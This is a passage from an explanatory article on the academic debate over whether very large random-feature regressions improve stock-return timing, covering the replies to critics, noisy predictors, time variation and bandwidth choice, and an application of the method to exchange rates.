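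양 gives two answers from the reply. The first is that the average of many small models is in effect a large model. The second is that small models can reach a high Sharpe ratio under Buncic's method but do much worse on other measures, such as the information ratio. The theory of random features supports the first answer, since averaging ten models removes the peak at p = n in much the same way as adding features does. An average of 1,000 regressions with two features each uses 2,000 different features, even though each regression has only two coefficients.

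The reply builds on this to argue for a "virtue of ensemble complexity", meaning that an analyst gains by combining many models. That amounts to accepting part of Buncic's point. If averaging small regressions works as well as fitting one huge regression, then the curve in the original study understated how well small models can perform, and the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the average small or large. The disagreement over the information ratio is more substantial, because that ratio separates timing ability from simply holding stocks, and the two sides differ on the facts.

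### Noisy predictors and relations that change

Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi of Oxford argued in 2025 that errors in the predictors limit the benefits of larger models. In their theory, the Sharpe ratio can fall as the model grows, and it did fall in the market data once they added enough noise to the predictors.

According to 양, Malamud and Kelly respond that this theory is a special case of their own, that any model breaks down with enough added noise, and that results on artificially noisy data conflict with those on the real data. The worked Sharpe ratio example allows a rough check on the first claim. If every predictor is given measurement noise with the same variance as the predictor itself, the model loses half of the signal, which acts as extra noise in training. Without a penalty, the monthly Sharpe ratio drops from 0.034 to 0.017 at γ = 5 and from 0.050 to 0.025 at γ =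 10. The curve is half as high but still rises. It would fall only if the noise were worse in the predictors that the analyst adds later. How noisy the actual predictors are is an empirical question that adding artificial noise cannot answer.

Kilic summarises a related paper by Cartea and Shi, which shows that in the limit of the smallest samples, the link between model size and performance is mechanical and does not reflect learning. This result agrees with Nagel's.

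The study of posterior drift adds evidence that the strategy's success varies a lot over time. It reran the original test on separate 15-year periods. The average monthly return, in the units of the volatility-scaled strategy, was 0.04 over the full sample, 0.005 in 1975–1989 and 0.07 in 2005–2019. These returns are not adjusted for market exposure, so part of the difference could come from the market's own performance.

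The study also varied the bandwidth, the number that multiplies each weighted sum of predictors, which Kelly and colleagues fixed at 2 in their main test. Higher values gave steadier results across periods, but the average return shrank toward zero. This follows from the kernel formula. In the stylised case, today's similarity to the previous month is 0.40 with a bandwidth of 2. Doubling the bandwidth multiplies the exponent by four and cuts the similarity to 0.40⁴, or 0.026. No past month then closely resembles today, so the forecast is close to zero whatever the returns were. Like the penalty, the bandwidth controls how much the model shrinks its forecasts.

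New data would help more than further tests on the same history. The samples in Nagel and in Guo and colleagues both end in 2020, as the original study's does. The years since then provide a new sample, but the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over six years is about 0.4, which is larger than the whole effect in dispute.

### The same method on exchange rates

Kilic, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, applied the method to eight currencies against the US dollar. Exchange rates are a demanding test because economic models have failed for four decades to consistently beat the standard benchmark, a random walk, which predicts no change. He kept the 12,000 features and the penalty of 1,000. To address several of the criticisms, he averaged forecasts across the random draws before measuring performance, did not rescale the features within each window, and ran every test with and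 without an intercept.

With short windows, the large model reduced the squared error by up to 97% compared with ordinary regression. This gain came from shrinkage and did not carry over to the comparison with the random walk. The model beat the random walk for three of the eight currencies when it used predictors from central banks' interest-rate rules, but only for the Japanese yen when it used traditional monetary variables. Averaged over the currencies, the out-of-sample R² was not above zero at any penalty or window length.

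The intercept also mattered for the trading results. A portfolio of all eight currencies reached an annual Sharpe ratio of almost 0.40 with 120-month windows and no intercept. Including the intercept made the returns insignificant. Kilic concludes that the features had been standing in for the missing intercept, so the model was picking up each currency's average drift. With 12-month windows the intercept made little difference, and the portfolio's returns were not significant with or without it.

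He also used Kelly and colleagues' own theory to estimate how much signal each feature carries. The estimate was indistinguishable from zero and implied a best penalty about 10¹² to 10¹³ times the one used for stocks. That penalty is effectively infinite, as the theory prescribes when there is no signal. The theory predicts gains from larger models only where the features carry some signal, so it correctly implied no such gains for exchange rates.
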